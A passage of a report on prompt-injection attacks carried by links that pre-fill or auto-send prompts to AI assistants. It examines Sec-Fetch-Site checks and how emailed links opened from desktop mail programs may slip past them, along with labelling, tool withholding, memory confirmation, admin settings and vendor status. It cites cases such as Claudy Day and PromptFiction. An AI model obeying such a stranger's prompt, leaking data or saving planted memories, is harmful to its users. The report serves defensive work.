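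| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `same-origin` | The link leads to the same host | `books.example.org/titles` |
| `same-site` | The link leads to another host under the same registered domain | `login.example.org` |
| `cross-site` | The link leads to a different registered domain | `books.example.com` |
| `none` | No website caused the request | The user types an address or opens a bookmark |

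The browser sends `none` if the user caused the request directly. Otherwise it compares the site that started the request with every address in the chain of redirects. If any of those addresses belongs to a different site, the value is `cross-site`. In Claudy Day, a click on a Google advert led through claude.com to claude.ai. The value would have been `cross-site`, even though claude.com is Anthropic's own domain.

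A hostile website cannot forge the value, because browsers do not let a page's scripts set headers that begin with `Sec-`. An attacker's own program could send any header, but it would not have the victim's cookies.

The assistant's server can read the header when the browser requests the page, and then let the page either send the prompt or only fill the box. Chrome has sent the header since version 76, Firefox since version 90 and Safari since version 16.4. Older browsers omit the header, which is different from sending the value `none`. A cautious product would treat a request without the header as if it came from an untrusted link.

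The header identifies the site where the user clicked, not who wrote the link. If an assistant's website hosts a forum or shared conversations, a stranger can post a prompt link there, and a click on it may count as `same-origin` or `same-site`.

#### Five ways to open the same link

Suppose that an assistant sends a prompt automatically only if the value is `none`, and otherwise just fills the box. The same prompt link would then have these effects:

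| How the user opens the link | Value | Sent automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Presses Greenrow's button on its website | `cross-site` | No |
| Types the address, or uses a search shortcut | `none` | Yes |
| Opens a bookmark | `none` | Yes |
| Clicks it in an email on a webmail site | `cross-site` | No |
| Clicks it in a desktop mail program | `none` in Chromium browsers and current Firefox | Yes |

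The rule works well for typed questions, because the person who presses Enter has usually written the prompt, but less well for bookmarks, because a user can save a stranger's link and open it months later. W3C also suggests keeping `none` through redirects, so that short links still work when people paste them into the address bar. As a result, a pasted short link can deliver a prompt the user has never seen.

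#### Links from desktop mail programs

The specification does not settle whether `none` applies to links opened from a desktop mail program. W3C reserves the value for requests that no website controls, such as those made from the address bar or a bookmark. It calls the phrase that defines these requests "somewhat poorly defined" and expects browsers to differ.

A link opened from another program can look to a site like a typed address, because the browser may send `Sec-Fetch-Site: none` for both. In 2021, smonsarr.junk reported in *Firefox 90 opens urls from third-party apps with Sec-Fetch-Site* that Chromium, the basis of Chrome and Edge, sent `none` for such links, while Firefox sent `cross-site`. The reporter argued that `none` was right because the link didn't come from another site.

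A browser developer objected in the discussion that clicking a link in a messaging app is no different from clicking it in the same message on a website, since a stranger may have written the message in either case. The opposing case was Scenari, a content-editing system whose servers rejected `cross-site` requests. Its users often opened links from a desktop program, and those links stopped working in the new Firefox. Mozilla changed Firefox to send `none` for such links from version 92.

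Browsers withhold Strict cookies when the user follows a link from another site. *xdg-open bypassing SameSite=Strict* (grape mingijung, 2025) reported that browsers do send these cookies when a link is opened from a Linux mail or messaging program, because they treat the link as a typed address. *Re* (Šijanec, 2025), a reply on the same mailing list, reported the same result on Windows 11 with Firefox and Edge, using links in a WordPad document. These tests did not measure Sec-Fetch-Site, but they support the Firefox discussion because the browser has to make a similar judgement about who started the request.

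An attacker who emails a prompt link could therefore get past a check that trusts `none` if the victim opens the link from a desktop email program. If the victim opened it from a webmail site, the link would only fill the prompt box. No one has published a test of this against an AI assistant.

Browser errors can cause the same problem. In 2023, developers discussing a bug in WebKit, Safari's engine, noted that `none` is never correct for a page loading in a frame on another page.

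The header cannot protect app links at all, because a `claude://` address reaches the program without a web request that could carry it.

#### ChatGPT after the header check

Tenable reported that OpenAI's July 2025 protections against automatic sending used this header, but the exact rule is not public. On 19 November 2025, a user replying to Jeloudev's complaint reported still being able to start an instant ChatGPT search from the address bar, which is consistent with a rule that allowed automatic sending for questions typed there.

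In *It's Dead Jim?*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, another user complained that a ChatGPT search shortcut had stopped sending questions the day before and now only opened a prompt box. The post probably dates from the second half of 2025, because the shortcut selected a GPT-5 model and the user had relied on ChatGPT's search since its preview "last year". In *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query*, eeriemyxi (2026) wrote on 31 January 2026 that ChatGPT filled the box from the `q` or `prompt` parameter but deliberately did not send the text, for security reasons.

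OpenAI most likely blocked automatic sending for clicked links first, then stopped it for typed questions as well around the end of 2025. It has not explained the second change. The uncertainty about links from mail programs would be a good reason for it, since the origin of a click doesn't matter if the product never sends a link's prompt automatically.

eeriemyxi published a script that restores automatic sending for anyone who installs it. The script is only 784 bytes long, and a script on the page cannot read the header of the request that loaded it. It would therefore probably send strangers' prompts as readily as the user's own searches.

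### Labelling the text

Some products label pre-filled text so the user knows that someone else may have written it. The clearest example is Claude Code's label, "Prompt from an external link". Qoder, a programming tool, goes further by showing the text and asking the user to confirm before putting it in the box, so at that point the user cannot mistake it for something they typed.

Labeling a prompt that came from a link interferes with almost no legitimate uses, but the user still has to decide whether to send it. Claude Code's documentation does not mention a label that stays in the conversation after the user sends the prompt. Such a label would help someone who later wonders why the assistant behaved oddly.

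### Withholding tools at the start

A product could withhold connectors, web access and memory until the user has sent a message of their own. The model could then answer a stranger's prompt but not search the user's mailbox for it. Luz suggests a weaker restriction, in which the product asks the user before any tool use on the first prompt.

When Luz tested Claude, Claude could not fetch web pages until the second exchange, so a prompt from a link could not immediately make it send data out in a web address. The attack still succeeded because Claude could already search past chats and run code. Withholding web fetching therefore does little to protect data if another tool can send it out.

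A hostile prompt can also take effect later in a conversation. The hidden rule in Luz's PromptFiction attack did nothing until the user asked for a program. A product that withholds tools only at the start of a conversation would have made them available by then. To stop this, the product would have to keep that restriction throughout any conversation that began with a link, or remove the link's text from the model's input before allowing tools.

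The control would also interrupt useful links. An engineer who opens a link from a monitoring alert wants the assistant to read the error logs at once. A user who types a calendar question in the address bar would have to send a second message before getting an answer. Restricting only clicked links would avoid the extra step for the calendar user, but it would depend on the Sec-Fetch-Site header and so miss some emailed links.

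Anthropic's Claude Desktop requires users to confirm every folder named in a link, even if they have trusted that folder before. In Claude Code, a session opened from a link follows the same permission rules and trust prompts as any other session, so someone who has already trusted the folder may not see another prompt about it.

### Asking before saving a memory

If Greenrow's prompt made the assistant ask "Save Greenrow as a trusted source?", the reader could refuse the memory and keep the summary. A short question about one thing would be easier to judge than a long prompt. Asking would not prevent data theft or cover a background process that learns from old chats without saving a separate entry. It would also interrupt people each time they mentioned a preference worth keeping.

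None of the main assistants' documentation mentions such a question. ChatGPT has shown a notice after saving a memory, and Microsoft lists "user visibility and control over stored memories" among its safeguards. Both help users find and delete an entry later.

Coding tools already ask for confirmation before a link adds a lasting instruction. According to Cursor's *Deeplinks*, a link can create a rule for the editor's assistant, such as always using a strict style of code, but the user must review and confirm the rule first. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can import files of reusable prompts and instructions from links, but it asks where to save the file and then asks for confirmation. An assistant could likewise ask for confirmation when a link tries to save something to memory, and still save the user's own preferences without asking.

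### Administrator switches

An organisation can turn off some prompt links for all its staff. Claude Code's `disableDeepLinkRegistration` setting stops the program from registering as the handler for `claude-cli://` links. Administrators can enforce this setting so that employees cannot turn the links back on. Cursor also lets team administrators disable its links.

These switches block hostile links but also useful ones, such as those in a company's own emergency procedures. They can also cover fewer links than their names suggest. Anthropic notes that the Claude Code setting applies only to `claude-cli://` links. Claude Desktop handles `claude://` links separately, and the VS Code extension has its own prefix, so an administrator who changes only one setting may leave the other two kinds of link enabled.

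Microsoft does not recommend or support managing Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat by blocking domains or URLs, because this can make the apps that contain it fail. Companies can still reduce the harm a prompt can do by checking which apps staff have connected to Copilot and whether each connection is necessary, as Varonis advises.

### What the assistants do in late 2026

Published evidence is better for ChatGPT and Claude than for the other assistants. "Undocumented" in this table means that neither a vendor's public document nor a dated test settles the point:

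| Assistant | Treatment of a prompt link | Latest evidence | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fills the box and waits | eeriemyxi, January 2026 | Whether any links still send automatically |
| Claude website | Fills the box and waits | Luz, July 2026 | How it handles HTML tags |
| Claude Desktop | Fills the box and waits | Anthropic's help page; Luz, July 2026 | Any label showing that the text came from a link |
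| Copilot, consumer version | Automatic sending through `autorun` repaired | Varonis, August 2026 | Whether `q` still fills the box |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Flaw that let search text act as instructions repaired | Microsoft, June 2026 | How it now separates searches from instructions |
| Gemini | No documented prompt parameter | Google's Chrome shortcut uses a header | Whether any unofficial parameter works |
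| Perplexity | Accepts a question in `q` | Microsoft's list, February 2026 | Whether it sends the question at once |
| Grok | Accepts a prompt in `q` | Microsoft's list, February 2026 | Whether it sends the prompt at once |
| Rovo | No longer runs a prompt from a link | Bugcrowd record, July 2026 | Whether it still fills the box |

Varonis and Techzine disagree about how Copilot handles the `q` parameter, so that remains unresolved. Perplexity's links lead to a search page, so Perplexity probably runs the query immediately, as an ordinary search engine would.

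The ChatGPT row is based on a script author's description from ten months earlier. OpenAI's Chrome extension, which offers automatic searches, may have its own route. Vendors can change this behaviour on their servers without an announcement, and Jeloudev and *It's Dead Jim?* both report such changes.

### Coding tools and app builders

Makers of coding tools state their rules more openly, probably because they want other companies to build links to their products. A mistake can also do more damage there, since these tools can change files and run commands. Their documents describe these rules:

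| Product | What the link does | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opens a session with the prompt in the box | "not sent until you press Enter" |
| Cursor | Fills the chat box | "Deeplinks never trigger automatic execution" |
| Qoder | Shows the text, then fills the box | "without sending it automatically" |
| VS Code | Imports a prompt or instruction file | Asks for a destination and confirmation |
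| Lovable | Fills the box with a description of an app | "Prompt links never start a build on their own" |
| Replit | Opens the service with a prompt and settings | "populates the prompt and settings", which leaves sending unclear |

GitHub describes links that start a session in its Copilot app with a "pre-filled kickoff prompt". A link to Anthropic's mobile app can fill in the prompt box for a new Claude Code session and preselect the session's mode.

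Anthropic promises on its Claude Code page that nothing reaches the model "until you read what was filled in and press Enter", but the software can't ensure that users read the text before pressing Enter. Cursor requires users to "review and confirm", but it too can enforce only the confirmation.

A rule for one product also may not apply to another from the same company, as PromptFiction showed.

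Lovable's change shows that an app builder can stop sending prompts automatically and still support prompt links. People who used links to start builds without a person present lose that ability. Lovable offers programmers a separate interface for managing existing projects, which is better suited to automation because a program can identify itself with a key, whereas a stranger's link would use the account of whoever clicked it.

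### Advice that vendors have not adopted

Most of the vendors whose automatic sending researchers exposed have stopped it, at least for the routes in the reports. They have been slower to adopt advice that would limit a prompt after the user sends it:

| Advice | Source | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Remove HTML tags from link text | Luz | Anthropic fixed the hidden text but has not published its method |
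| Ask before using tools on the first prompt | Luz | No main assistant documents this as a general rule |
| Treat outside text as untrusted throughout the task | Varonis | No vendor documents this for prompts from links |
| Connect fewer accounts and turn off unused tools | Varonis | Left to users and administrators |
| Give browsers an "untrusted" mode for links from other programs | Linux security teams | Browser makers were considering fixes in June 2025 |

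Varonis complained that Rovo did not label sessions started by a link. Neither Atlassian nor the makers of the other main assistants document any lasting mark that identifies these sessions.

Vendors may use undisclosed protections. But every user who opened a link would see a request for approval on the first prompt, so the lack of any mention of such requests is fairly good evidence that they are rare. The likely reason is that they would inconvenience honest users, who connect their email to an assistant because they want it to answer questions without asking permission each time.

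The proposed browser mode would help every website that relies on Sec-Fetch-Site, including AI assistants. A mail program would signal to the browser that a link came from outside, and the browser would stop treating it as if the user had typed it. The Linux teams suggested that browsers add the mode first and programs that open links adopt it afterwards, so the check would remain incomplete until both had changed.
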